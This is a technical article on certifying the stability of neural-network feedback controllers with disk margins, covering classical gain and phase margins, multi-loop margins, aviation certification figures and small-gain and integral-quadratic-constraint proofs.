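# Certifying the stability of neural-network controllers with disk margins

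## Feedback loops, stability and the need for a margin

A feedback controller continually measures a physical system's behavior and corrects the commands it sends to that system. Cruise control and aircraft autopilots work this way. Traditionally, an engineer writes the rule that turns measurements into commands. A neural network can replace that rule and may outperform it. The network is a function with many adjustable numbers that a training program tunes, but standard training does not guarantee that the controlled system will remain stable.

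Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler present a way to provide such a guarantee in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024). They require the controller to meet a disk margin, which measures how much the strength and timing of the signals in the loop can change simultaneously before the loop becomes unstable. US Federal Aviation Administration regulations already include simpler margins, and the subject rests on a few ideas from control theory that predate neural-network control.

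### The loop and its parts

Engineers call the physical system the *plant*. In cruise control, the plant is the car, which takes a throttle command as input and produces a speed as output. The *controller* compares that speed with the set speed and computes the next throttle command. The plant and controller together form the *closed loop*, in which each one's output feeds into the other. Engineers design the controller using a mathematical model of the car, called the *nominal plant*, which always differs somewhat from the real car.

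A closed loop is *stable* if it settles after a disturbance. When a gust slows the car, a stable loop brings the speed back to the set value. An unstable loop overcorrects, and each swing in speed is larger than the one before.

Much of the theory concerns *linear time-invariant* (LTI) systems, whose linear equations do not change with time. A weight on a spring is close to LTI for small movements, because doubling the push doubles the motion and the same push an hour later gives the same motion. A motor that has reached its voltage limit is not linear, because a larger command produces no more force.

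If a sine wave drives a stable LTI system, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, with a different height and a shift in time. The ratio of the output height to the input height is the gain at that frequency, and the shift, expressed as an angle, is the phase. The *frequency response* gives a complex number at each frequency, whose length is the gain and whose angle is the phase. For example, a thermometer in a water bath behaves roughly like G(s) = 1/(s + 1). Setting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1 and ω is the frequency in radians per second, gives the frequency response, which is 1/(1 + j) at ω = 1. At that frequency, the thermometer reading swings through 71% of the true temperature range and lags the true temperature by a phase of 45°.

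The *loop transfer function* L is the product of the plant's and the controller's transfer functions. It describes how one trip around the loop changes a signal, apart from the minus sign that makes the feedback corrective. The *sensitivity* S = 1/(1 + L) is the factor by which feedback changes the effect of a disturbance on the output. At a frequency where L = 9, S is 0.1, so feedback removes 90% of the disturbance's effect. Where L is close to −1, the denominator is nearly zero and feedback amplifies the disturbance. Where L is exactly −1, a sine wave returns unchanged from each trip around the loop and sustains itself. The loop is then at the edge of stability, so −1 is called the *critical point*.

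A neural network is not LTI, so analyzing its feedback loop requires tools that do not depend on sine waves. One is the *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is zero at the resting state, positive everywhere else, and falling along every motion. Energy nearly plays this role for a pendulum with friction, because friction reduces it until the pendulum hangs still. If such a function exists, the system must settle, and we can know this without solving the equations of motion.

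The other tool is the *L2 gain*. A signal's energy is the integral of its square over all time, and a system's L2 gain is the square root of the largest ratio of output energy to input energy over all inputs of finite energy. *Frequency Domain Analysis*, a textbook chapter by Åström and Murray, explains that the L2 gain of a stable LTI system equals the peak of its frequency response. The thermometer therefore has an L2 gain of 1. A valve that clips large commands has no frequency response in the strict sense, but its output is never larger than its input, so its L2 gain is at most 1. The same chapter states the small gain theorem, which says that a feedback loop of two stable systems is stable if the product of their L2 gains is below 1. The theorem also holds for nonlinear systems, but it can be very conservative because it ignores the phase of the signals.

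### Controllers trained on reward

To produce a *learned* controller, the designer chooses the network's layout and a reward, which scores the controller's behaviour at each moment. A reinforcement learning algorithm then repeatedly runs the controller in a simulator and adjusts the network's parameters to increase the total score. This score measures performance only on the simulated plant.

Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, followed this route from simulator to hardware with a pendulum balanced on a motor-driven cart. The reward was one point for every hundredth of a second in which the cart stayed within 0.2 metres of the centre of its track and the pendulum within 0.2 radians of upright. They trained the same architecture twice, once on a detailed model of the laboratory rig and once on a simplified linear model that left out friction. Both networks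 balanced the pendulum in simulation, and the one trained on the simplified model also did so on the detailed model, although the cart strayed slightly past its limit.

That second result did not hold on the real rig. The network from the simplified model failed in three of five runs, and in the other two the cart and pendulum shook rapidly and never settled. The network from the detailed model balanced the pendulum and recovered from taps of up to about 14 degrees. Five runs are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and a sensitivity analysis only suggests the cause, a neglected friction coefficient on the cart. Still, the network from the simplified model had earned a high reward and then done well in a more accurate simulator before it failed on hardware.

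The mismatch often lies in the actuators, the motors and valves that carry out the commands. *DRL-Based Pose Control for Double-Ackermann Robots Under Actuation Uncertainties* (2026) tested a driving policy trained in a simulator whose wheels responded instantly. The policy succeeded in up to 100% of trials in that simulator. In a second simulator with acceleration limits and delays, success fell to 45% with the position threshold at 15 cm, and to 25% at 10 cm. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) treats the same kind of gap as multiplicative uncertainty, in which the real plant equals the simulated plant times an unknown factor close to one, and stability margins are based on the same model.

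### Gain and phase margins

Suppose the real plant is f times the nominal plant, so that the loop transfer function changes from L to fL. The design assumed f = 1. In *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020) review the two classical measures of how far f can move from 1 before the loop becomes unstable.

For the *gain margin*, f is a positive real number g. The margin is a pair of limits, one below 1 and one above, such that the loop is stable for every g between them. For the *phase margin*, f has magnitude 1 and only its angle varies. The margin is the largest angle φ such that the loop is stable for every phase shift smaller than φ in either direction.

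Their worked example is a loop with

L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10).

The closed loop has its poles where 1 + L(s) = 0. Each pole contributes a motion to the response, and that motion dies away if the real part of the pole is negative. Here the poles are −9.33 and −0.33 ± 1.91j, so the loop is stable. With the gain multiplied by g, the poles become the roots of

s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10 + 25g = 0.

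The loop reaches the edge of stability when a root lies on the imaginary axis, that is, when s = jω solves the equation. The imaginary part is then ω(10 − ω²) = 0, which gives ω² = 10, or ω ≈ 3.16 radians per second. The real part gives 10 + 25g = 10ω² = 100, so the upper gain margin is g = 3.6. The lower gain margin is zero because the loop remains stable however far the gain falls.

The phase margin is measured at the frequency where L has length 1, which here is 1.78 radians per second. The angle of L at that frequency is about −150.9°, so the phase margin is 29.1°, the extra lag that would bring the angle to −180° and L to −1. An unmodelled delay of roughly 0.29 seconds would add that much lag.

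Typical requirements are a gain margin of 6 decibels (a factor of two) in either direction and a phase margin of 45°. This loop exceeds the gain requirement but does not meet the phase requirement.

Maximizing reward can leave a controller with almost no stability margin. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) ran a simple policy search on a standard control problem with noisy, partial measurements. The best controller had a cost 8.3% above the theoretical optimum. Its gain margins were 0.9633 and 1.0109 and its phase margin was 0.331°, so the loop would become unstable if the real plant's gain were 1.1% higher than the simulated plant's. The exact optimum is even more fragile, with an upper gain margin of 1.0007 and a phase margin of 0.070°. A longer search converges to that optimum, so it would have increased the reward but made the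 controller less robust.

The plant in this experiment is a known hard case, which the control theorist John Doyle used to show that optimal controllers of this type can have arbitrarily small margins. The controller was linear, with four adjustable parameters, and not a neural network. The result proves that a controller can earn high reward without being robust, but it does not show how often this happens in practice.

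### When both margins are good and the loop is fragile

A very small gain or phase margin shows that a loop is close to instability. However, a small change can also destabilise a loop whose gain and phase margins are both large, and in that case the margins give no warning.

As ω runs through all frequencies, the point L(jω) traces the *Nyquist curve* in the complex plane. Its distance from the critical point −1 is |1 + L|, the inverse of |S|. A change of gain stretches or shrinks the curve about the origin, and a change of phase rotates it. The gain margin therefore depends only on where the curve crosses the negative real axis, and the phase margin only on where it crosses the circle of radius 1. The University of Illinois lecture *Margins from Nyquist Plots* describes them as distances to −1 along two specific directions. Between those crossings, the curve can bend towards −1 without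 affecting either margin. The lecture gives a rule of thumb that the curve should stay at least 0.4 from −1 at all frequencies.

*Frequency Domain Analysis* gives an example with a gain margin of 266 and a phase margin of 70°, both far beyond usual requirements. The Nyquist curve nevertheless comes within 0.27 of −1, and the closed loop oscillates heavily after a step command.

Seiler and colleagues construct a more extreme case, a loop L = N/D of seventh order with

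N(s) = −47.252s⁷ − 20.234s⁶ − 135.4086s⁵ + 61.6166s⁴ + 804.6454s³ + 600.0611s² + 59.1451s + 1.888

D(s) = 99.8696s⁷ + 175.5045s⁶ + 673.7378s⁵ + 890.5109s⁴ + 553.1742s³ − 49.2268s² + 12.1448s + 1.

The loop's phase margin is 45° and its gain margins are 0.2 and 2.1, so it meets the typical requirements for both. But |1 + L|, computed from these coefficients, falls to about 0.12 near 2.35 radians per second, where the Nyquist curve is closest to −1 and L is roughly −0.91 − 0.08j. The loop remains stable if its gain alone doubles or its lag alone increases by 44°, but a combination of 10% more gain and about 5° more lag moves that point to −1, bringing the loop to the edge of instability.

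The third-order loop does much better by this measure, with a closest approach of about 0.40, even though its phase margin is only 29.1°. Ranking the two loops by phase margin would therefore favor the fragile one.

Real plants vary in gain and phase together. Seiler and colleagues show frequency responses that Seagate measured on many hard disk drives, alongside the simple model used for design. The model and measurements agree up to 2–3 radians per second on a normalised scale. Above that, the drives differ from the model in both gain and phase. A fixed rule such as a 45° phase margin may be enough for a slow controller on these drives but too little for a fast one.

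Seiler and colleagues argue that this fault rarely troubled earlier engineers because they shaped loops by hand on graphs, using controllers too simple to have the degrees of freedom that produce it. Automated design over a rich class of controllers removes that accidental protection. An optimiser can improve the gain margin and the phase margin while it degrades robustness to simultaneous changes in gain and phase, since nothing in its objective penalises a curve that bends towards −1 between the two crossings. Neural networks are a very rich class of controllers, and a plain reward includes neither margin. This argument rests on what an optimiser is free to do, not on a survey of trained networks, but it is reason enough to set the requirement on combined changes from the start.

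### Certificates and test runs

A *certificate* is a mathematical object that proves stability and that anyone can recheck without repeating the search that found it. In a simple example, the plant is ẋ = ax + u, where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change, u the command, and a an unknown number no greater than 1. The controller is u = −2x, so the closed loop is ẋ = (a − 2)x. The candidate Lyapunov function V = x² changes at the rate 2xẋ = 2(a − 2)x², which is at most −2x² for every permitted a. V therefore falls whenever x is not zero, so the loop is stable.

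That one line of algebra covers infinitely many plants and every starting point, and it still holds if a drifts over time. A thousand simulations would test only a thousand pairs of a and starting point, each for a limited time. For a neural-network loop, the function V becomes a quadratic form in many variables. Junnarkar and colleagues' certificate consists of one matrix that defines this form and two sets of non-negative weights. If these satisfy a single matrix inequality, the controller stabilises every plant in a stated class.

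Xu and Tran also estimated from which starting points their controllers would recover, using 80,979 simulated starts of 40 seconds each. The network trained on the detailed model recovered from 57% of them, and the network trained on the simplified model from 20%, with the detailed model as the plant in both cases. These percentages are useful for comparing the two controllers, but they do not measure a share of any fixed region, because Xu and Tran sampled around starting points that had already worked. They also found a thinly sampled hole near the upright position, and judged it reasonable to assume that the hole is stable because stable points surround it. It probably is, but a proof of stability would not need that assumption.

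Tests are still needed alongside proofs. A single run that diverges shows that a controller is unsafe for that plant, whereas a failed search for a certificate may only mean that the method was too weak. Hardware runs can also reveal that the real plant is outside the class the proof covers. In the small example, the proof covers every a up to 1. If the real plant has a = 3, its state grows without limit under the same controller, even though the proof is correct.

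## Setting the requirement as a disk of gain and phase changes

Before looking for a proof, a designer has to specify how far the real plant may differ from the nominal one. With a disk margin, the designer does this by choosing a set of complex numbers. As with the classical margins, the real loop is f times the nominal loop L, but f can be any number in the set, so gain and phase can change together.

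### The size and skew of the disk

Seiler and colleagues define the set as

D(α, σ) = { (1 + ((1 − σ)/2)δ) / (1 − ((1 + σ)/2)δ) : δ complex, |δ| < α }.

The number δ is the deviation from the model. At δ = 0, the factor f is 1 and the model is exact. As δ varies over a disk of radius α around zero, f varies over a region around 1, which in most practical cases is also a disk. The parameter α is called the size and σ the skew.

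The region crosses the real axis at δ = −α and δ = α. These two points give the smallest and largest pure gain change in the set:

γ_min = (2 − α(1 − σ)) / (2 + α(1 + σ)) and γ_max = (2 + α(1 − σ)) / (2 − α(1 + σ)).

With σ = 0 and α = 2/3, for example, the gain may fall to 0.5 or rise to 2. The skew σ shifts this range. With σ = 0.2 and α = 0.75, the range is 0.48 to 2.36, so the gain may rise by a factor of 2.36 but fall only by a factor of 2.07.

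Three values of σ cover most uses. At σ = 0 the gain can rise and fall by the same factor, which is reasonable when the designer knows little about how the plant varies. At σ = −1 the formula reduces to f = 1 + δ, a disk of radius α centred on 1. This is the multiplicative uncertainty model of robust control, which lets the gain rise and fall by the same absolute amount. At σ = +1 the formula reduces to f = 1/(1 − δ), which lets the gain rise by a larger factor than it can fall. In this case the margin is the distance from the Nyquist curve to the critical point −1.

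A designer who does know the likely variation can start from it and look for the smallest set that covers it. Suppose a worn valve's gain may fall by up to half but can never rise by more than a quarter. Solving the two equations above for γ_min = 0.5 and γ_max = 1.25 gives σ = −3 and α = 1/3. A set with σ = 0 that reached down to 0.5 would also include a doubling of the gain, which the valve cannot produce.

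The region is a disk when α < 2/|1 + σ|, a half-plane when α = 2/|1 + σ|, and the outside of a disk when α is larger. With σ = 0, the half-plane occurs at α = 2 and contains every f with a positive real part.

### The formula for LTI loops

To find the margin of a given loop, start from f = 1, where the closed loop is stable, and move f away. The closed-loop poles move continuously, so the loop stays stable until one of them reaches the imaginary axis, where 1 + fL(jω) = 0. Putting the definition of f into this equation and clearing the fraction gives

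2 − (1 + σ)δ + (2 + (1 − σ)δ)L = 0.

Collecting the terms in δ, dividing by 2(1 + L) and using S = 1/(1 + L) leaves

(S(jω) + (σ − 1)/2) δ = 1.

At each frequency, then, the smallest deviation that brings the loop to the edge of instability has length 1/|S + (σ − 1)/2|. The disk margin is the smallest of these lengths over all frequencies:

α_max = 1 / ‖S + (σ − 1)/2‖∞,

where ‖·‖∞ denotes the peak length of a frequency response. For an LTI loop with one input this result is exact. No factor inside D(α_max, σ) destabilises the loop, and at least one factor on the boundary does. The formula does presuppose that the nominal closed loop is stable, which an engineer has to check separately.

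With σ = 0, the formula also implies that α_max cannot exceed 2 for a physical loop. The loop gain L tends to 0 at high frequencies, so S tends to 1 and the expression inside the norm tends to 1/2.

The earlier loop, L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10), has classical margins of a factor of 3.6 in gain and 29.1° in phase. With σ = 0, the length of S − 1/2 peaks at 2.18, at a frequency just below 2 rad/s, so the disk margin is 1/2.18 = 0.46. This guarantees stability for gain factors from 0.63 to 1.59 and for phase changes up to 25.8°. Both guarantees are weaker than the classical margins because the disk must also exclude combined gain and phase changes that destabilise the loop.

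The same calculation identifies the most dangerous combination. At the peak, δ = 1/(S − 1/2) = 0.212 − 0.406j, and the corresponding factor is

f = (2 + δ)/(2 − δ) = 1.128 − 0.483j.

Its length is 1.23 and its angle is −23°. A gain increase of 23% together with 23° of extra lag therefore brings this loop to the edge of instability, although the loop would remain stable with either change alone.

A constant complex factor is not something an engineer can build or simulate, but a first-order filter can take the same value at the critical frequency and stay on the boundary of the disk at all others. For this loop the filter is

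f(s) = (0.627s + 3.226)/(s + 2.024).

The worst-case filter multiplies slow signals by 1.59 and fast ones by 0.63. Seiler and colleagues print its last coefficient as 2.2024, but their value of δ gives 2.024, and with 2.024 the closed loop does have a pair of poles on the imaginary axis. They suggest inserting such a filter into a detailed nonlinear simulation to see the effect of the worst case there.

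A loop's disk margin depends on the skew. The table shows this loop's disk margin, calculated from the formula, for three skews. T = 1 − S is the complementary sensitivity, the closed-loop response from command to output.

| σ | Formula | α_max | Guaranteed gain range | Guaranteed phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/‖T‖∞ | 0.49 | 0.51 to 1.49 | 28.2° |
| 0 | 1/‖(S − T)/2‖∞ | 0.46 | 0.63 to 1.59 | 25.8° |
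| +1 | 1/‖S‖∞ | 0.40 | 0.71 to 1.67 | 23.2° |

A value of α therefore has no meaning without its skew σ, and the choice of skew can decide whether a loop passes. Covering the valve described above requires α = 1/3 at σ = −3. This loop has a margin of 0.41 at that skew, so it tolerates every variation in the valve's set. At σ = 0, covering the same valve requires α = 0.667, but the loop's margin is only 0.46, so a designer who used that skew would reject the loop.

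The disk margin also shows that the seventh-order loop is fragile, even though it met both classical requirements. Its disk margin for σ = 0, computed from the coefficients, is about 0.13, which guarantees stability only for gain increases of up to 14% or phase changes of up to about 7°.

### Converting to decibels and degrees

Most engineers think about margins in decibels and degrees. The guaranteed gain range runs from γ_min to γ_max. The guaranteed phase φ is the angle at which the boundary of the disk meets the circle of radius 1, and it satisfies

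cos φ = (1 + γ_min γ_max) / (γ_min + γ_max).

For σ = 0 the two limits are inverses of each other, and the conversions become simple:

gain factor = (2 + α)/(2 − α) and phase = 2·arctan(α/2).

| α (σ = 0) | Gain range | In decibels | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.353 | 0.70 to 1.43 | ±3.1 dB | 20° |
| 0.667 | 0.50 to 2.00 | ±6.0 dB | 36.9° |
| 0.828 | 0.41 to 2.41 | ±7.7 dB | 45° |
| 1.155 | 0.27 to 3.73 | ±11.4 dB | 60° |

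A designer can turn a pair of classical gain and phase requirements into a disk requirement by solving each formula for α and taking the larger result. A gain factor g requires α = 2(g − 1)/(g + 1), and a phase φ requires α = 2·tan(φ/2). For the common pair of 6 dB and 45°, the gain requires α = 0.667 and the phase requires α = 0.828, so guaranteeing both takes α = 0.828. Using α = 0.667 would guarantee only 36.9° of phase.

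The figures in each row apply to one change at a time. For σ = 0, if the gain changes by a factor g, the phase that the loop can tolerate at the same moment follows from

cos φ = (g + 1/g) / (γ_min + γ_max).

At α = 0.828, a loop tolerates a phase change of up to 40° if its gain has risen by half, and up to 28° if its gain has doubled.

A loop with a gain margin of exactly 6 dB can have a disk margin of at most 0.667, so it fails the 0.828 requirement however good its phase margin is. On a Nyquist plot, the requirement means that the curve must stay outside the disk that crosses the real axis at −2.41 and −0.41.

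### What aviation authorities ask for

Junnarkar and colleagues give only a general citation for the gain and phase margins in the regulations of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). For large aeroplanes, the closest provision is section 25.629 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. This binding section covers flutter and related instabilities, in which the airflow and the flexible structure amplify each other's motion. Its text, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires freedom from such instability at speeds up to 15% beyond the design dive envelope, and says that "a proper margin of stability must exist" at all speeds up to the design dive speed. The 15% is a margin of airspeed, and the passage sets no figure for gain or phase.

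The FAA's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024) is an advisory circular on how manufacturers can show compliance. It states that the structure's vibration modes must have "adequate" gain and phase margins for any single feedback loop of the control system, but that paragraph does not define "adequate" in decibels or degrees. The circular is not legally binding, and a manufacturer may propose another method.

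*Aeroelastic certification with EASA* (Garcia, 2026) lists phase and gain margins of ±60° and 6 dB as required where the control system interacts with the structure. Elena Garcia, a structures expert at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), attributes these figures to a Certification Review Item, a document in which EASA settles a particular issue within an aircraft's certification. A manufacturer therefore receives them through its own certification project. Garcia notes that the general European provision, CS 25.629, is harmonised with the American one. Her slides do not give the conditions under which a manufacturer has to demonstrate the margins, so the figures indicate the size of the requirement but cannot replace the Certification Review Item.

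The familiar margins of 6 dB of gain and 45° of phase are a convention. Seiler and colleagues call them typical but cite no rule for them. A designer working on a certified aircraft needs the figures that the certification authority has set for that project.

EASA's 60° is considerably more demanding than 45°. With σ = 0, it needs α = 1.155, which also guarantees a gain margin of 11.4 dB, well beyond the required 6 dB. Other skews fit the 6 dB and 60° requirements more closely. With σ = −1 and α = 1, the set allows any gain between 0 and 2 and any phase up to 60°, and the loop meets the requirement if the magnitude of T never exceeds 1. Someone translating a regulatory figure into a disk should therefore choose the skew as well as the size.

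### Several inputs at once

The FAA circular covers any *single* feedback loop. Aircraft and spacecraft have several loops, and all of them can differ from the model at the same time. Seiler and colleagues use a simplified model of a spinning satellite, with two inputs and two outputs, to show how misleading it can be to measure each loop's margin separately.

To test one input, an engineer leaves the other at its nominal value and treats everything else as a single loop. For the satellite, this gives L = 1/s. The sensitivity is S = s/(s + 1), so S − 1/2 = (s − 1)/(2(s + 1)), which has magnitude 1/2 at every frequency. The disk margin is therefore α = 2, the highest possible value for σ = 0. The result is the same at the other input and at both outputs. The satellite stays stable under any positive gain combined with any phase shift below 90°, as long as the change affects only one input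 or output.

Now let both input gains change, by factors f₁ and f₂. The closed-loop poles are the roots of

s² + (f₁ + f₂)s + f₁f₂ + 100(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) = 0.

Both roots have negative real parts exactly when both coefficients, f₁ + f₂ and the constant term, are positive. If f₂ = 1, the term with the factor 100 vanishes and the constant term is f₁, so the loop is stable for every positive f₁. If f₁ = 0.9 and f₂ = 1.1, the constant term is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 and the satellite is unstable. Single-loop tests can't detect the large term because they hold either f₁ or f₂ at 1, which makes one of the two brackets zero.

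The *multi-loop disk margin* closes this gap. It is the largest α for which the loop stays stable when every channel has its own, independently chosen factor in D(α, σ). For the satellite's two inputs with σ = 0, it is 0.0997, which allows gains between 0.905 and 1.105. If the two outputs may vary as well, it drops to 0.0498, which allows gain changes of about 5% in each channel. Junnarkar and colleagues use the multi-loop form for their requirement, with an independent deviation at each plant input.

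To compute this margin, write each factor with its own deviation δᵢ and collect the deviations in a diagonal matrix Δ. The rest of the loop becomes a matrix M of transfer functions, which takes the place of S + (σ − 1)/2. The condition for a pole on the imaginary axis, previously (S + (σ − 1)/2)δ = 1, becomes det(I − MΔ) = 0. At each frequency, find the diagonal Δ that satisfies this equation and whose largest |δᵢ| is as small as possible. The inverse of that smallest size is the *structured singular value* μ(M), and

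α_max = 1 / (peak of μ(M) over all frequencies).

With one channel, μ(M) is |M|, and the margin reduces to the earlier formula. With several channels, the exact value of μ is hard to compute, so software calculates an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound on μ gives a margin that is safe to quote, and the lower bound limits how much larger the true margin could be.

The satellite is an extreme case, but the effect also appears in ordinary designs. Seiler and colleagues analyse a controller for an aircraft's pitch rate and vertical acceleration, using a model linearised around an operating point. With changes at the plant input alone, the disk margin is 0.774, which guarantees stability for gains from 0.44 to 2.26 or phase changes of up to 42.3°. When they also let the vertical aerodynamic force and the pitching moment vary independently, the margin falls to 0.428 and the gain range shrinks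 to 0.65–1.54.

*Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (Lavretsky and Krstic, 2026) reports single-loop and joint margins for a simulated F-16 controller. The aileron loop alone has a gain margin of 30.6 dB and a phase margin of 103°, and the rudder loop alone has margins of 31.1 dB and 79°. When both loops change at once, the guaranteed gain range is −5.7 to +23.1 dB and the guaranteed phase range is ±55°.

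The joint figures come from the smallest singular value of I + L, the matrix counterpart of the distance |1 + L|. Its minimum over frequency is 0.93, which is a disk margin with σ = +1. This converts to gain limits of 1/1.93 = 0.52 (−5.7 dB) and 1/0.07 ≈ 14 (+23.1 dB), and a phase limit of 2·arcsin(0.93/2) = 55°. The calculation also allows perturbations that couple the two channels, which the structured singular value would exclude. The true multi-loop margin may therefore be larger, and part of the drop from 79° to 55° may come from the method rather than the second loop.

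Numerically, the single-loop results easily exceed 6 dB and 60°, but the joint guarantee falls slightly short of both. Whether such an aircraft would comply depends on whether the certification project requires single-loop or joint margins.

### Reading the margin against frequency

The disk margin is a minimum over all frequencies. Before taking that minimum, an engineer can plot the margin at each frequency,

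α_max(ω) = 1 / |S(jω) + (σ − 1)/2|,

which is the smallest deviation that puts a pole at jω. The lowest point of the curve is the disk margin, and its position is the critical frequency. Each point on the curve converts to decibels and degrees in the same way as before.

Seiler and colleagues give an example with a lightly damped resonance near 10 radians per second:

L(s) = 6.25(s + 3)(s + 5) / (s(s + 1)²(s² + 0.18s + 100)).

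With σ = 0, the formula gives a minimum margin of about 0.72 near 0.8 radians per second, slightly above the frequency at which the loop gain passes through 1. The margin then climbs to about 1.8 at 3 radians per second. It dips again to about 0.92 just below 10 radians per second, because the resonance raises the loop gain there. Beyond the resonance, the margin approaches the ceiling of 2.

The loop may be most at risk at a frequency other than the one where its margin is lowest, because the model's accuracy also varies with frequency. Suppose the model's gain is correct to within 20% near 0.8 radians per second. Covering that error takes a margin of 0.18, and the loop has 0.72. Near the resonance, a small error in the damping changes the height of the peak a lot, so the gain might be wrong by a factor of 3. Covering that error takes a margin of 1.0, but the loop has only 0.92. A set large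 enough to cover the error at the resonance therefore contains changes that destabilise the loop, even though the margin there is higher than near 0.8 radians per second.

The Seagate hard disk drives present the same difficulty because their model errors grow with frequency. A requirement with a constant α applies the same disk at every frequency, so the designer has to set α for the band with the largest model error. This makes the requirement stricter than necessary in the other bands.

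## Which plants a disk margin covers

So far, the difference between the real loop and the model has been LTI, with a fixed complex factor f at each frequency. Real actuators also weaken as they heat up and stop responding at their limits, and neither effect is LTI. A neural-network controller is not LTI either, so its loop has no Nyquist curve to keep away from −1. To handle such actuators and controllers, Junnarkar and colleagues replace the number δ with an unknown system and bound only its L2 gain.

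### From a disk to an unknown block

Let ũ be the command that the controller sends and u the input that the plant receives. The nominal model assumes that they are equal. Junnarkar and colleagues place an uncertainty block Δ between them:

u = ũ + w, v = ũ + ((1 + σ)/2)w, w = Δ(v).

If Δ multiplies its input by a number δ, the last two equations give v = ũ/(1 − ((1 + σ)/2)δ). Substituting this into the first equation gives u = fũ, where f is the factor that defines the disk D(α, σ). So the block form describes the same errors as before.

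The preprint also shows the transfer function from ũ to u with a plus sign inside the inverse. The sign should be a minus, as the preprint's block equations show. With a plus and σ = 0, the numerator and denominator of f would cancel, leaving f = 1 for every Δ.

When σ = 0, the signal w = u − ũ is the difference between what the plant receives and what the controller sent, and v = (u + ũ)/2 is their average. If the L2 gain of Δ is at most α, the energy of w is at most α² times the energy of v.

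The plant class M_α contains every plant obtained from the nominal one by a block Δ with L2 gain below α, whether Δ is LTI, time-varying or nonlinear. Junnarkar and colleagues say that a controller satisfies the disk margin D(α, σ) if it stabilises every plant in M_α. For a plant with several inputs, Δ is diagonal, so the class excludes plants in which the perturbation makes one actuator affect another.

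To find out whether a particular LTI error belongs to M_α, solve the disk formula for δ:

δ = 2(f − 1) / ((1 − σ) + (1 + σ)f), which for σ = 0 is δ = 2(f − 1)/(f + 1).

The resulting δ has to be a stable system, and its frequency response has to stay below α at every frequency.

### The small-gain argument

The nominal plant and the controller together form M, the part of the loop that turns w into v. For an LTI loop, ũ = −Tw, where T is the complementary sensitivity. Since T = 1 − S, it follows that M = S + (σ − 1)/2, the expression in the disk margin formula.

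Let m be the L2 gain of M and a the L2 gain of Δ. Write ‖v‖ₜ for the square root of the energy of v up to time t, and let d be the part of v caused by outside disturbances and the starting state. The nominal loop is stable, so d has finite energy whenever the disturbances do.

1. The known part of the loop gives ‖v‖ₜ ≤ m‖w‖ₜ + ‖d‖.
2. The unknown block gives ‖w‖ₜ ≤ a‖v‖ₜ.
3. Putting the second inequality into the first gives (1 − ma)‖v‖ₜ ≤ ‖d‖.
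4. If ma < 1, dividing gives ‖v‖ₜ ≤ ‖d‖/(1 − ma).

The right-hand side does not depend on t, so v has finite energy over all time, and so does w. A stable LTI system driven by a signal of finite energy settles, so the loop is stable. The steps use energies up to a finite time because the total energy is not known to be finite until the proof is complete, and subtracting one infinite quantity from another in step 3 would be invalid. The proof also requires the loop's equations to have a solution and Δ to be causal, meaning that its output up to time t depends only on its input up to time t.

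The argument depends on Δ only through its gain a. If m is at most 1/α, the argument works for every block with a gain below α, and hence for all of M_α. The loop with L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10) has m = 2.18 at σ = 0. For α = 0.353, mα is 0.77, so the loop is stable for the whole class. The bound in step 4 is 4.3 times ‖d‖ for the worst members, so stability does not imply good performance near the edge of the class.

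For an LTI loop with one input, allowing nonlinear and time-varying blocks does not reduce the margin. The small-gain argument covers all of them up to α = 1/m, and at that value an LTI block can already destabilise the loop, as the worst-case filter that Seiler and colleagues build for this example does. With several inputs, the margin may be smaller than for LTI blocks alone, because the proof can no longer rely on the blocks being time-invariant.

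### One inequality for the whole class

A neural network in the controller makes M nonlinear, so M's L2 gain is hard to compute and its response to w and d together is no longer the sum of its responses to each. A Lyapunov-type function avoids both problems, as a one-state example shows.

Take the plant ẋ = u, the controller ũ = −x, and σ = 0. Then ẋ = −x + w and v = −x + w/2. With V = 1.5x², direct calculation gives

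V̇ + v² − w² = −2(x − w/2)² − w²/4.

This holds for all numbers x and w, whatever produced w. The right-hand side is never positive, so integrating from 0 to t gives

V(x(t)) + ∫(v² − w²) ≤ V(x(0)).

If Δ has an L2 gain of at most 1, the integral is never negative, and V cannot exceed its starting value. The right-hand side of the identity is strictly negative unless x and w are both zero, so x has finite energy and settles at zero. This proves stability for every plant in M₁, which includes all constant gains between 1/3 and 3 and also covers nonlinear and time-varying errors.

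As a check, a plant with a gain of 3 gives w = v = −2x, so v² − w² = 0 and both sides of the identity equal −9x².

The general inequality to prove is V̇ + λ(α²v² − w²) ≤ 0, where the solver can vary the multiplier λ, which is 1 in the example. V may rise for a while, because a block with memory can store energy and return it later. The bound on Δ holds for the accumulated energy, not at each instant, so it is an *integral quadratic constraint*.

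Megretski and Rantzer turned such constraints into a general method in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (1997). Their companion report from the same year describes the method's three steps. The analyst separates the system into a known LTI part and a difficult block Δ, describes Δ by quadratic constraints, and searches for multipliers with which the LTI part satisfies the opposite inequality. This search means solving a set of linear matrix inequalities.

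Their theorem also requires that the loop can be deformed continuously from a simple stable one, with the conditions holding throughout. They show why with an example in which G(s) = 2/(s + 1) and Δ = 1 are connected in positive feedback. This loop is unstable, with a pole at s = 1, but they give a quadratic expression for which both inequalities hold. Only the condition that covers shrinking Δ to zero fails. A bound on the L2 gain of Δ always meets that condition, since shrinking Δ only lowers its gain.

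The 1997 theorem works in the frequency domain with constraints that need to hold only over infinite time. The proof with V requires the constraints to hold up to every finite time and V to be nonnegative. Seiler showed in *Stability Analysis With Dissipation Inequalities and Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2015) that a class of frequency-domain constraints can be rewritten to meet both requirements, so computations with a Lyapunov-type function can use them too.

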